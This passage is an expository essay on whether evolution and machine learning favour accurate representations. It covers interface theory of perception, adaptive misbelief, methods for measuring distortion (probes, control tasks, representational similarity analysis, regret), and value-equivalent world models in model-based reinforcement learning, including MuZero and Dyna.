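
Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, try to show that payoffs almost never follow the structure of the world. With $n$ world states and $m$ possible payoffs, there are $m^n$ payoff functions. They leave out those that never reach the highest payoff, of which there are $(m-1)^n$. Of the rest, about

$$2\binom{n+m-2}{m-1}$$

rise or fall steadily with the world state, which means that they preserve its order. With ten world states and ten payoffs, this is about one function in 67,000, and the share approaches zero as the numbers grow. Three more theorems reach similar conclusions for two kinds of symmetry and for the structures that underlie probability. Prakash and colleagues conclude that selection almost surely makes our perception of such structures false.

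The result depends on counting every payoff function as equally likely. Most of these functions are jagged, so a pool with slightly more salt may be worth far more or far less, at random. Prakash and colleagues defend equal weights as the only unbiased choice, and ask anyone who prefers other weights to justify them. Berke and colleagues justify other weights by arguing that if nearby amounts of salt had unrelated payoffs, a frog with limited senses would gain nothing from sensing salt. The senses that evolve should therefore be those for which similar states have similar payoffs.

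Smooth payoffs can still peak in the middle, so smoothness alone doesn't make selection favour veridical perception. Prakash and colleagues argue that even if such payoffs come close to preserving the world's structure, they would also come close to preserving countless structures that the world lacks.

A more serious gap is that Prakash and colleagues define a payoff function for one organism, in one condition, performing one kind of action, but an organism uses the same perception across many conditions and actions. In their own example, a eucalyptus leaf feeds a hungry koala but does nothing for a koala that wants to mate, though the koala sees the leaf with the same eyes in both cases. A proof that no single payoff function preserves the order of the world therefore does not show what kind of perception serves many payoff functions best.

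### When payoffs change

The vision scientist Barton Anderson raised this problem for animals that have to keep their bodies in balance. Too little salt and too much salt are both bad but call for opposite responses, so an animal that sensed only "bad" would not know whether to seek salt or avoid it. Hoffman and colleagues reply that the animal could try an action, then continue or reverse it depending on whether its condition improved. They add that food contains far too many nutrients for any animal to track them all, and that megapode birds fend for themselves from the day they hatch, using only inherited senses.

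Trial and error can work, but each wrong try sets the animal back, and one that can taste the difference chooses correctly at once. The point about nutrients is fair, but it supports the claim that perception leaves things out, not that it misrepresents them. The megapodes show that inherited senses can be good enough, but not whether those senses track salt or payoffs.

Hummel extends the objection to changes in the environment. If the best amount of a resource is 50 today and 75 tomorrow, an animal that perceives 25 and 75 as the same can no longer find the best amount, while one that perceives larger amounts as larger can learn a new preference. Singh and Prakash answer that an interface could adapt just as quickly. But changing the animal's preferences cannot restore a distinction its senses don't make, so its senses would have to change. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor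 Accurate Perception*, added environmental change to the evolutionary model and found that perception that is at least partly accurate then does better. Martínez, in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, presents a family of game-theoretic counterexamples to Hoffman's argument.

Berke and colleagues tested what happens when animals have many goals. They argue that human senses don't change to suit each goal. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Psychologists still dispute how far goals can alter perception, so the argument depends on the senses being fixed.

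In the simulations, a resource comes in 11 amounts, and each agent sees every amount as either red or green. Inherited "genes" set the colours, which stay fixed for life. A strategy counts as veridical if all the amounts below some point on the scale are one colour and all those above it are the other. About 99% of the random strategies in the first generation were not veridical. In each of 100 rounds, an agent gets a payoff function and a choice of 2 to 11 amounts. It calculates which colour has the higher average payoff and picks an amount of that colour. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 genes has a 0.1% chance of mutating. The simulations excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall, which would have favoured veridical strategies.

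They tested nine different numbers of payoff functions, running 1,000 simulations for each number, with 1,000 agents and 1,500 generations per simulation. With a single payoff function, a veridical strategy was the most common at the end of only 8% of simulations, which largely reproduces the earlier results of Hoffman's group. The share rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

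Veridical strategies can win even when an animal has only two goals, as long as the goals differ enough. In a second set of simulations, with two payoff functions, these strategies won about 10% of the time when the functions were nearly identical, 91% when they overlapped by half, and 100% when they overlapped by a tenth. With 2,000 functions, 82% of the surviving agents split the scale as evenly as possible, into five amounts and six. The float in the water tank would do best with a similar split if its operator had many different decisions to make. A theorem about artificial agents with many goals also links general competence to an accurate model of the world.

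Singh and Prakash accept that animals have many payoff functions. They suggest that evolution groups similar ones and gives each group its own representation, tuned to payoffs rather than to truth. Berke and colleagues agree that specialised perception could evolve if an animal had more perceptual dimensions than tasks. They also agree that the winners in their simulations are still interfaces, in the sense that selection shaped them only through payoffs, but they claim that the fittest interface can also be a true one. The simulations cannot settle whether space and time are real, because both groups build the true order of the resource into the model.

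### False beliefs

Even if selection can favour accurate senses, it might also favour inaccurate beliefs. In *Error Management Theory* (2000), the psychologists Haselton and Buss argue that when one kind of mistake has regularly harmed reproductive success more than another, evolution produces a bias towards the less harmful mistake. In courtship, they suggest, ancestral men lost more by missing a woman's interest than by pursuing a woman who had none, so men evolved to overestimate interest. Singh and Prakash cite a study by Perilloux and colleagues that fits this pattern. Men were more likely to overestimate women's interest if they sought short-term relationships or rated themselves as more attractive, and they overestimated it more when the woman was attractive.

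The bias towards the less harmful mistake follows from the same calculation as the fishmonger's low order, but the calculation concerns actions. Suppose a hiker hears a rustle that has a 5% chance of being a snake. Stepping around it does 1 unit of harm and a bite does 100. Walking on has an expected harm of 5, so the hiker should step around. A hiker who is wrongly certain of a snake also steps around, and so gains nothing from the error.

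The false belief does harm when the hiker uses it to make a different decision. If the path is too narrow to step aside and turning back means a loss of 20, the accurate hiker walks on, with an expected loss of 5. The hiker who is certain there is a snake turns back and loses 15 more on average. A cautious rule for acting can avoid this because its threshold can differ between decisions, whereas a false belief exaggerates the risk equally in all of them.

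An exaggerated belief can still pass the repair test if the rule for acting stays the same. If the hiker steps aside only for dangers that seem more likely than not, correcting the belief to 5% leads to more bites. The belief is then useful in the same way as the short distance readings in the car with the tuned brakes, and lowering the hiker's threshold would work as well. The findings on courtship show that men overestimate women's interest, but not that men with accurate beliefs and a bolder rule for approaching women would have fewer children.

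McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, include this distinction in their definition of an adaptive misbelief. The false belief must have been systematically useful in the evolutionary past, be more than a cautious policy for action, and be useful in itself rather than a side effect of a useful system. This rules out most of the candidates they consider, including those from error management. Only positive illusions remain, in which people overrate their own abilities, their control over events and their prospects.

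Positive illusions are a better candidate for useful error because a belief can do more than guide its holder's choices. Confidence may reduce stress, keep someone working at a hard task or impress a rival. A rule for acting cautiously or boldly cannot easily produce the same effects. The argument that accurate probabilities can never hurt a decision-maker depends on beliefs having no such effects. However, much of the evidence that positive illusions help consists of correlations between optimism and good health, which could also arise because healthy people have more reason to be optimistic.

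## How should a distortion be measured against the truth?

The dispute over Hummel's coloured bands was about which standard of accuracy to use. Researchers can avoid such disputes by choosing the standard before they look at the results. They need to name the true quantity and its units, decide how to read the model's estimate, and state which differences between the two they will ignore.

### The bias curve

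Suppose three objects are 10, 11 and 30 metres from a car. Model A estimates these distances as 8, 8.8 and 24 metres, and Model B estimates them as 11, 10 and 30. Model A's errors grow with distance when measured in metres (2, 2.2 and 6), but each is 20% of the true distance. The choice of units therefore affects which errors look serious. The root-mean-square error is 3.87 metres for Model A and 0.82 metres for Model B, and four-fifths of Model A's squared error comes from the farthest object. Metres are the right unit for braking, because a car at a given speed needs a certain number of metres to stop.

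One reading per object cannot separate bias from noise. For that, researchers take many readings at each true value, average the errors, and plot the averages against the true values to get a bias curve. Suppose a third estimator reads 16 metres on average when the true distance is 10, 50 when it is 50, and 84 when it is 90, with a variance of 4 each time. Its bias curve falls from +6 through 0 to −6. At each true value $x$, the mean squared error splits into squared bias and variance:

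$$E[(\hat{x}-x)^2 \mid x] = \big(E[\hat{x}\mid x]-x\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{x}\mid x).$$

This gives 36 + 4, 0 + 4 and 36 + 4. The average is 28, of which 24 is squared bias and 4 is variance. Someone who pooled all the readings first would find an average error of zero and mistake the whole 28 for noise.

Small samples distort the split in the other direction, because the average of $n$ readings is noisy and this noise adds the variance divided by $n$ to the apparent squared bias. Researchers should subtract that term. With four readings and a variance of 4, for example, an unbiased estimator would appear to have a squared bias of about 1.

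Most trained networks always give the same output for the same image, so any variance must come from something the researchers change, such as the lighting or the random starting point of training. What they choose to change affects what counts as bias. If one trained copy of a network always overestimates length and another always underestimates it, each copy has a systematic error, but the training method may have none.

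A plot of a distortion should have the true value on the horizontal axis. In the earlier shrinkage example, the best estimate of a quantity that varied around zero was a fifth of the reading. When the true value is 2, that estimate averages 0.4, a bias of −1.6. But across all cases where the estimate is 0.4, the true value also averages 0.4, so a plot against the estimate would show no distortion. That plot is still worth making, because it shows whether someone who has only the estimate can use it without correction.

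### Reading the estimate

If the model outputs the quantity, researchers can use the output directly. For a quantity inside the network, they usually need a probe, a small model that they train to predict the quantity from the network's activations. The kind of probe they choose can create a distortion or hide one.

The logarithmic scale described earlier stores 10, 100 and 1,000 metres as 1, 2 and 3. A linear probe can only multiply the stored number by one constant and add another. Its least-squares fit to these three points gives −125, 370 and 865 metres, so the bias curve shows errors of −135, +270 and −135. A probe that raises 10 to the power of the stored number would have no error. The linear probe's errors are also the network's errors only if the network decodes the stored numbers linearly too.

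The best readout is the one the system itself uses. Baker and colleagues note that researchers often use a linear probe as a stand-in for the next stage of processing, although single neurons can do more than a linear probe. Information that only a specialised decoder can extract is, they say, like an encrypted file, which represents its contents only to those with the key. One alternative to a probe is "stitching", in which researchers feed the activations of one network into the later layers of another and measure how well the combination performs.

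A probe can hide a distortion because it is trained to match the truth. If an internal state always reads a fifth too short, a linear probe will learn to multiply it by 1.25, and its output will show no bias. To avoid this, researchers can fit the probe under one set of conditions, freeze it, and test it under others. If a probe fitted in clear weather reads 10% short in fog, that shows fog shifts the network's internal state, but it doesn't show whether the state was right in clear weather.

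### Control tasks for probes

A strong probe can also find information that the network does not use. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. For example, a probe might recover the distance to an obstacle from the raw pixels of a pair of camera images, before the network has computed anything.

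Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure how much a probe can learn by itself. In one experiment, probes labelled words with one of 45 parts of speech, using the activations of a language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Grammar does not help predict these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

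| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one, but it memorises so well that the gain is weak evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

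The method assumes that success on the control task comes only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, after a probe that had been highly selective in other tests scored 74.48% on random labels. The objection has some merit, because random labels are easier to memorise when the network's activations make words easy to tell apart, so success depends partly on the network. Low selectivity therefore leaves it unclear whether the network has the information.

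For a numerical quantity such as distance, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) adapts the idea by shuffling the true values among the examples and training the probe again. The score is

$$1 - \frac{\text{error on the real values}}{\text{error on the shuffled values}}.$$

If the probe is off by 3 metres on the real distances and by 12 on the shuffled ones, the score is 0.75.

A good control must also account for the probe's most likely shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, and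 all 50 main probes still beat their controls. Similarly, a distance probe might identify a room and give the typical distance for that room. Shuffling the distances among pictures of the same room would test for this.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that the information is there, not that the network uses it.

### Which differences to forgive

Researchers often adjust a model's estimates before scoring them. They may add a constant to every estimate, multiply every estimate by a positive constant, or apply any change that keeps the estimates in order. These are the root-mean-square errors of the two models, in metres, after the best adjustment of each kind:

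| Adjustment | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 0.82 |
| Shift | 1.84 | 0.82 |
| Rescaling | 0 | 0.82 |
| Any order-preserving change | 0 | 0.41 |

Rescaling corrects Model A completely, because its only error is a factor of 0.8. No order-preserving adjustment can fix Model B, which has the two nearest objects in the wrong order. Such an adjustment can at best bring both readings very close to 10.5.

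Which adjustments are fair depends on what the estimates are for. Brakes that engage at a fixed distance need distances in real metres, so no adjustment is fair. A system that only picks the nearest object needs only the order of the distances. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner that picks the action with the lowest predicted cost makes the same choice if all the costs shift by the same amount or scale up by the same factor.

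Adjustments are easy to overlook in published scores. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for world models that generate video of robots at work, rescales depth using the median before comparing it with the truth, because depth estimated from a single camera has no definite scale. Matching the medians would multiply Model A's outputs by 1.25 (11/8.8) and give it a perfect score. Researchers who rescale should therefore also report the factor, which in Model A's case is the distortion.

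### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares internal states with the truth without a probe. It has five steps:

1. Choose a set of stimuli, such as photographs of objects at known distances, and record the network's activations for each one.
2. Calculate how much the activations differ for every pair of stimuli, and put the results in a table called a dissimilarity matrix. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of activations.
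3. Make a second matrix from the truth, such as the difference in metres between each pair of objects.
4. Correlate the two matrices, counting each pair once. Many researchers correlate the ranks of the entries rather than their values.
5. Check that the correlation is higher than chance, for example by shuffling the stimuli many times.

Comparing matrices avoids the need to match units in one system to units in another, an advantage that *Representational geometry* emphasises. Researchers can also compare several versions of the truth. *The Neural Representational Space of Social Memory* uses separate matrices for the true connections in a social network and the connections participants believed existed, and compares both with brain activity.

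For the three objects, the true differences are 1, 20 and 19 metres. If we treat each model's output as its internal state, Model A's differences are 0.8, 16 and 15.2, which correlate perfectly with the true ones. Model B's are 1, 19 and 20. Model B has the nearest two objects the wrong way round, which lowers the rank correlation to 0.5 but the ordinary correlation only to 0.996.

RSA can miss much larger errors. A model that outputs 30, 29 and 10 for the same objects gets the differences right and earns a perfect score, but a system that uses it to find the nearest object will pick the farthest. RSA also cannot detect the error of the person in the prism glasses, because flipping a scene leaves the distances between objects unchanged. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the matrix as showing which distinctions a representation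 emphasises. The matrix can show whether a network spreads out short distances and compresses long ones, but not whether it gets any distance right.

A mismatch between the matrices can also be harmless. If one layer stretches its activations in some direction and the next layer shrinks them back, the dissimilarity matrix changes but the output does not. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, use this freedom to build a network that performs its task as well as possible even though its internal states for a set of items trace the shape of an elephant. They prove for simple two-layer networks that neither similar internal states nor similar behaviour guarantees the other, and their simulations suggest this holds for more complex networks too. Networks that must tolerate noise in their own weights have less of this freedom. An unusual matrix is therefore a reason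 to test the network's behaviour, but it isn't by itself evidence of an error.

### Accuracy and regret

Model B is closer to the truth than Model A for all three objects. But if a robot has to fetch the nearest one, Model A leads it to the object at 10 metres, for a decision regret of zero, and Model B leads it to the one at 11 metres, for a regret of 1 metre. An error of 6 metres on the farthest object doesn't affect the choice, but Model B's two errors of 1 metre make the robot choose the wrong object.

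A different decision can favour the other model. If the robot has to stop whenever an object is within 9 metres, Model A makes it stop for two objects that are farther away, and Model B makes no mistakes. Regret therefore depends on the decision as well as the model. It also depends on the test cases. If the objects were at 10, 20 and 30 metres, errors like these would not affect which one the robot fetched, and both models would have zero regret. Accuracy can reveal errors that don't affect a particular set of decisions, so researchers should report both accuracy and regret.

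Few tests of world models score the actions that predictions lead to. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, surveyed 160 benchmarks for robots and similar systems and found that 43 score predictions without acting on them, 113 score success at tasks, and only four turn predictions into actions and score the result. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls for testing both the parts and the whole, because success in the real world is the most faithful measure of usefulness but reveals little about what went wrong. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, propose reporting visual quality and usefulness separately. They also recommend comparing each system with a version that has the same controller but no world model, and with one that has perfect predictions.

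Lu and colleagues show why both scores are necessary. They ran 128 candidate plans from each starting situation in a simulator, so they knew which plan was best. Further training reduced prediction error by 23% in two cases. In the first, pushing a T-shaped block, this closed half the gap between the model's choices and choices based on the true outcomes. In the second, moving a cube, the average result changed by 0.02 centimetres (95% interval −0.47 to 0.50). Prediction error fell in all 18 combinations of model, task and training method, but choices clearly improved in only seven.

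Having the planner choose using the true outcomes also shows how much of the regret comes from the world model's errors. The planner in these experiments picks the outcome that looks most like an image of the goal, which isn't always the one that best completes the task. Any regret that remains with perfect predictions comes from this scoring rule, so a more accurate world model cannot remove it.

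In *WorldArena*, an overall score for video quality had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings but only 0.360 with success at planning actions. This fits the other evidence, but the planning test covered only six models. The 95% interval for the 0.360 correlation therefore runs from about −0.64 to 0.91, which allows almost any relationship between video quality and planning success.

Averages over tasks can hide large differences between controllers. *WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested robots on plugging in an HDMI cable and lifting a bottle. A controller with no world model succeeded in 20% of attempts with the cable and 80% with the bottle. A controller that used the world model Wan2.2 succeeded in 100% with the cable and 0% with the bottle. Both controllers average 50%. On the cable task, better touch prediction only sometimes went with better performance. Wan2.2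 had the highest touch-prediction score (0.746) and always succeeded, but a model that scored 0.456 never succeeded, while one that scored 0.278 succeeded in 70% of attempts.

How far ahead the system has to plan also matters. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), under one of two step limits, the success rates of three versions of a world model ranged from 14% to 80% depending on the distance to the goal. The version with the lowest error one step ahead was the worst of the three for distant goals.

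A report should therefore give accuracy and regret side by side for each task and condition, with an interval around each. These intervals can be wide. With 250 test scenes, a success rate of 90% has a margin of almost 4 points either way, which is larger than many reported improvements. Lu and colleagues run every model on the same scenes. Comparing the results scene by scene then narrows the interval for the difference between models, because a hard scene is hard for all of them.

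## Can a planner do better with an inaccurate model of its world?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, which changes the state of its environment and earns a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks its actions, so that the agent collects more reward over time. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a world model from its experience. It can then try out actions in the model, which takes fewer resources than trying them in reality and, for a robot, is safer.

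Many errors in a world model don't change the plan, so some inaccurate models are just as good as a perfect one. There is much less evidence that an inaccurate model can be better, and most of it concerns how fast an agent learns.

### Objective mismatch

Model-based methods usually repeat three steps. The agent acts and records what happens, a training procedure fits the model to the records, and a planner uses the model to find better actions. Training maximises likelihood, the probability the model gave to the states that actually followed, while planning maximises reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem this creates in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. People want the model to lead to good actions, but training improves its predictions, and better predictions don't guarantee better actions.

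There is a theoretical reason to aim for accuracy anyway. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a bound on how far a model can misjudge a policy. If $J$ is the total reward the policy really earns on average and $\hat{J}$ is the total the model predicts, then

$$|\hat{J} - J| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\varepsilon_m} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}\right).$$

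Here $\varepsilon_m$ is the model's prediction error on the recorded data, $\varepsilon_\pi$ is how far the policy departs from the one that gathered the data, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A more accurate model has a tighter guarantee, but the guarantee is very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards of at most 1, no policy can earn more than 100, yet the fraction in front of the brackets is about 14,000. Even for an unchanged policy, $\varepsilon_m$ would have to be below about five billionths to guarantee a misjudgement of less than 1. Planning is meant to change the policy, which makes the bound even weaker.

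Lambert and colleagues tested whether planners earn more reward with more accurate models in two simulated tasks. In cartpole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced, and in half-cheetah, a two-legged body has to run. They trained 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, and compared each model's likelihood with the average reward a planner earned using it over 10 trials. Planners tended to earn more reward with models that had higher likelihood on data from expert runs. There was no clear trend when they measured likelihood on data from the whole range of possible states. A good plan visits only a small part of that range, so accuracy elsewhere contributes little to the reward.

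They also tracked cartpole models during training on data from the whole range of states. The reward peaked and then fell while the overall prediction error was still slowly decreasing. But the error on the states that the planner visits had started to rise before the reward fell, so the earlier models were more accurate on those states, although they were less accurate overall.

In another experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a cartpole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They adjusted only the model's last layer, which holds about 1% of its adjustable numbers, searching for changes that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly, which shows that a model can have errors that make plans much worse without reducing its likelihood. Because they searched only for harmful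 errors, they could not have found a helpful one.

Comparisons between a few models can mislead when the models differ in more than accuracy. The three in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* also differed in how much of the past they took as input, which may explain why the most accurate one planned worst for distant goals. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models with the same total error, spread differently over the parts of the state, so any difference in planning must come from where the errors are. Planning success was only weakly related to total error, but closely related to error in the parts of the state that affect the decision. Lu and colleagues isolate a similar component of error in planners that work from images, and find that a fall in it predicts when further training will improve the choice of actions. They also combine the cost estimates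 of several saved versions of a model, which helps more when the versions make different errors of this kind.

### Remedies

As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues tried making errors count less in training the farther they were from an expert's path. This improved learning in cartpole when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the expert's path in advance. Training only on data very close to that path made performance worse, because the model became unreliable as soon as the cart strayed.

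Wei and colleagues found 46 papers that propose remedies. Some give more weight to data that resemble what the current policy encounters. Others make the planner part of the trained system, so that the result of a plan can adjust the model directly. A third group trains the model and the policy towards a single objective, which can produce a deliberately optimistic model. The most common approach is value equivalence, which requires the model to get values right but allows errors in everything else.

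### Value equivalence

A value function $v$ gives each state a number, usually an estimate of the total future reward that can be expected from it. Many planners improve this estimate with the Bellman update. For a policy $\pi$ and a state $s$, the update is

$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s) = E\big[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\big],$$

where $A$ is the action the policy takes, $r$ is the reward for it, and $S'$ is the next state. Repeating the update eventually gives the policy's true values. A planner that uses a model does the same calculation with the model's rewards and next states, which gives an update $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$.

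Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define value equivalence for a chosen set of policies $\Pi$ and a chosen set of functions $\mathcal{V}$. A model is value equivalent to the environment if

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for every } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and every } v \in \mathcal{V}.$$

Such a model may predict the wrong next state, as long as its predicted reward plus the discounted average value of its predicted next state is correct.

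Suppose a robot in a hall can take the left door to a red room, the right door to a blue room, or the stairs to a cellar. Both rooms have a charger and are worth 10, and the cellar is worth 4. If moving earns no reward and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the Bellman update gives 9 for either door and 3.6 for the stairs. A model that swaps the two rooms gives the same three numbers. The robot still goes through one of the doors and recharges, as it would with a perfect model, so the swap neither helps nor hurts it.

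The same error becomes harmful if the robot's new goal is to deliver a parcel to the blue room. The blue room is now worth 10, and the red room and the cellar are worth nothing. The right door should get a value of 9 and the left door 0, but the swapped model reverses these values, so the robot chooses the left door and takes the parcel to the red room.

The example also shows why fewer models qualify as the set of functions grows. Let $p_r$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ be the model's probabilities that the left door leads to the red room, the blue room or the cellar. They add up to 1. The charging goal requires

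$$10p_r + 10p_b + 4p_c = 10,$$

which forces $p_c$ to be 0 but allows any split between the two rooms. The parcel goal requires $10p_b = 0$. Together they leave only $p_r = 1$, which is the truth.

Each added function puts one more equation on the model's predictions for every action that the policies reveal. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds nothing new. For an environment with $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions whose rewards are known, Grimm and colleagues prove that $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave at most

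$$|S|\,\big(|S||A| - mk\big)$$

dimensions in which the model's probabilities can vary. The robot has four places and, if all three actions were available everywhere, three independent policies would cover them. The limit would then be 36 dimensions with one function, 24 with two, 12 with three and none with four, when only the true probabilities remain. The simulated animals of Berke and colleagues followed a similar pattern, in that perception which kept the true order of the world won more often as their goals multiplied.

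Value equivalence is most useful when a model has too little capacity to describe everything. Grimm and colleagues tested this on three small tasks, including cartpole and navigating four connected rooms. They collected data with random actions, limited the models' complexity, and compared training for value equivalence with training for likelihood. Over 30 runs, the value-equivalent models led to better policies than likelihood-trained models of the same size, especially when the limits were tight. A perfect model would satisfy every value equation, so value equivalence alone gives no reason to expect an inaccurate model to outperform a perfect one.

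A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), relaxes the definition. It requires only that each policy has the right long-run value in the model, so errors in individual steps may cancel out. Many models usually meet this requirement, even when it covers every policy. In the grid of four rooms, one such model contained diagonal moves that the environment does not allow, yet it gave every policy its correct value. Such a model always leads to an optimal plan, because policies rank in the same order in the model as in the environment.

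A planner is guaranteed to find an optimal policy if its model gives the correct value for every deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same state. Leaving out even one of these policies removes the guarantee, because it might be the only optimal one. The guarantee also depends on the rewards. A model that gives every policy the correct value when the reward is for recharging may give wrong values when the reward is for delivering parcels.

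### When training for values goes wrong

Training a model to get values right can introduce a harmful distortion. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) reports this in models that assign probabilities to several possible next states. The training procedure draws one of these states at random and compares its value with the value of the state that actually followed.

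Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 in 30% of cases and a state worth 0 in the rest, so its average value is 3. A correct model draws the two states in the same proportions. Its draw differs from the actual state in 42% of cases, for an average squared difference in value of 42. A false model that always predicts the worthless state is wrong in only 30% of cases, for an average of 30. Training therefore favours the false model, which gives the action a value of 0.

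Voelcker and colleagues propose correcting the score by subtracting the variance in value among the model's own draws. This variance is 21 for the correct model and 0 for the false one, so their scores become 21 and 30, and the correct model scores better. In 1,000 small random environments, the corrected method gave the most accurate values except when the environments were nearly deterministic. It also clearly improved one widely used form of value-based training on simulated humanoids, but made less difference on simulated dogs.

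On the dog tasks, models that predicted random outcomes did better than deterministic models, even though the simulator has no randomness. Voelcker and colleagues point out that predicted randomness can make it harder for the agent to exploit the model's mistakes. If that explains the result, the false randomness compensates for other errors and would be unnecessary in a perfect deterministic model.

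### What MuZero learns

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi and also plays Atari video games. Its world model turns the current state into a list of numbers and predicts how actions will change that list, instead of predicting the next board or screen. Training adjusts the model to predict rewards, values and the actions that MuZero's search will select.

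Grimm and colleagues show that reducing the training error of a simplified version of MuZero also reduces an upper limit on how far its model is from proper value equivalence. But this result covers only MuZero's current policy, and the guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for all deterministic policies. Adding past policies to the training slightly improved the median score on 57 Atari games.

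In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) examined how accurate the values are. They trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on Lunar Lander (a spacecraft-landing game) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards the models predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions earned.

Predictions a few steps ahead were very accurate for the policy that had gathered the data, but the errors grew with the number of steps. They were also larger for action sequences that this policy was unlikely to take. In cartpole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what planning can achieve, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model gives that policy a low value.

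MuZero limits the damage with a policy prior, a network that suggests how likely each action is to be good. At each point in the search, MuZero tries the action with the highest score

$$Q(a) + c\,\pi(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)},$$

where $Q(a)$ is the action's estimated value, $\pi(a)$ is its probability under the prior, $N(a)$ is how often the search has tried it, and $N$ is the total for all actions. The factor $c$ is about 1.25. After 100 tries of other actions, an untried action gets a bonus of about 6.3 if its prior probability is 50%, but only 0.13 if it is 1%. The search therefore mostly examines actions that resemble past behaviour. When He and colleagues compared searches in cartpole, those guided by the prior had smaller value errors than those that treated all actions alike.

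They also tested how well the agents planned without this guidance from the prior. To isolate the world model's contribution, they replaced MuZero's usual estimates of distant values with random sequences of actions inside the model. Unguided planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout and worked only partly in cartpole. Planning with the prior improved on the prior's own choices in cartpole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

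Replacing the learned model with the true one gave much better results in cartpole and Lunar Lander. By the repair test, the model's errors were harmful there, even though MuZero performs well overall. He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies. They studied small deterministic environments and one training method, and they caution that models trained with additional objectives may behave differently.

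### Can a false model be better than the true one?

Saleh, Martin and colleagues argue in *Should Models Be Accurate?* (2022) that a false model can be more useful than an accurate one because an agent can learn from it in fewer steps. They study Dyna, a method in which the agent updates its value estimates after each real step and then several more times with transitions from its model. A transition consists of a state, a reward and the next state.

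They describe a state by a list of features $\phi$ and estimate its value by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results, written $\theta^\top\phi$. If the next state has features $\phi'$, each transition changes the weights by

$$\alpha\,\big(r + \gamma\,\theta^\top\phi' - \theta^\top\phi\big)\,\phi,$$

where the step size $\alpha$ is a small number and the part in brackets is the error in the current estimate.

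They prove that in some environments, from some starting estimates, a false model can lead to the right values in fewer transitions than the true dynamics. The proof uses several states that have the same value and lead to the same places. Suppose four corridors all lead straight to an exit with a reward of 1. The agent has a separate weight for each corridor, all starting at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. A true transition starts in one corridor and raises that corridor's estimate to 0.1, so raising all four takes four transitions. A false model can generate a single transition that starts in all four corridors at once and raises all four estimates to 0.1.

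The published sketch of the proof doesn't mention that the model has to scale its features and reward, because the estimate for the merged state adds up the four weights. For example, each corridor's feature can be set to one half and the reward to 2. The first error is then 2, and each estimate rises by 0.1 × 2 × ½ = 0.1, exactly as it would after four true transitions. The estimates stop changing when they reach the correct value of 1.

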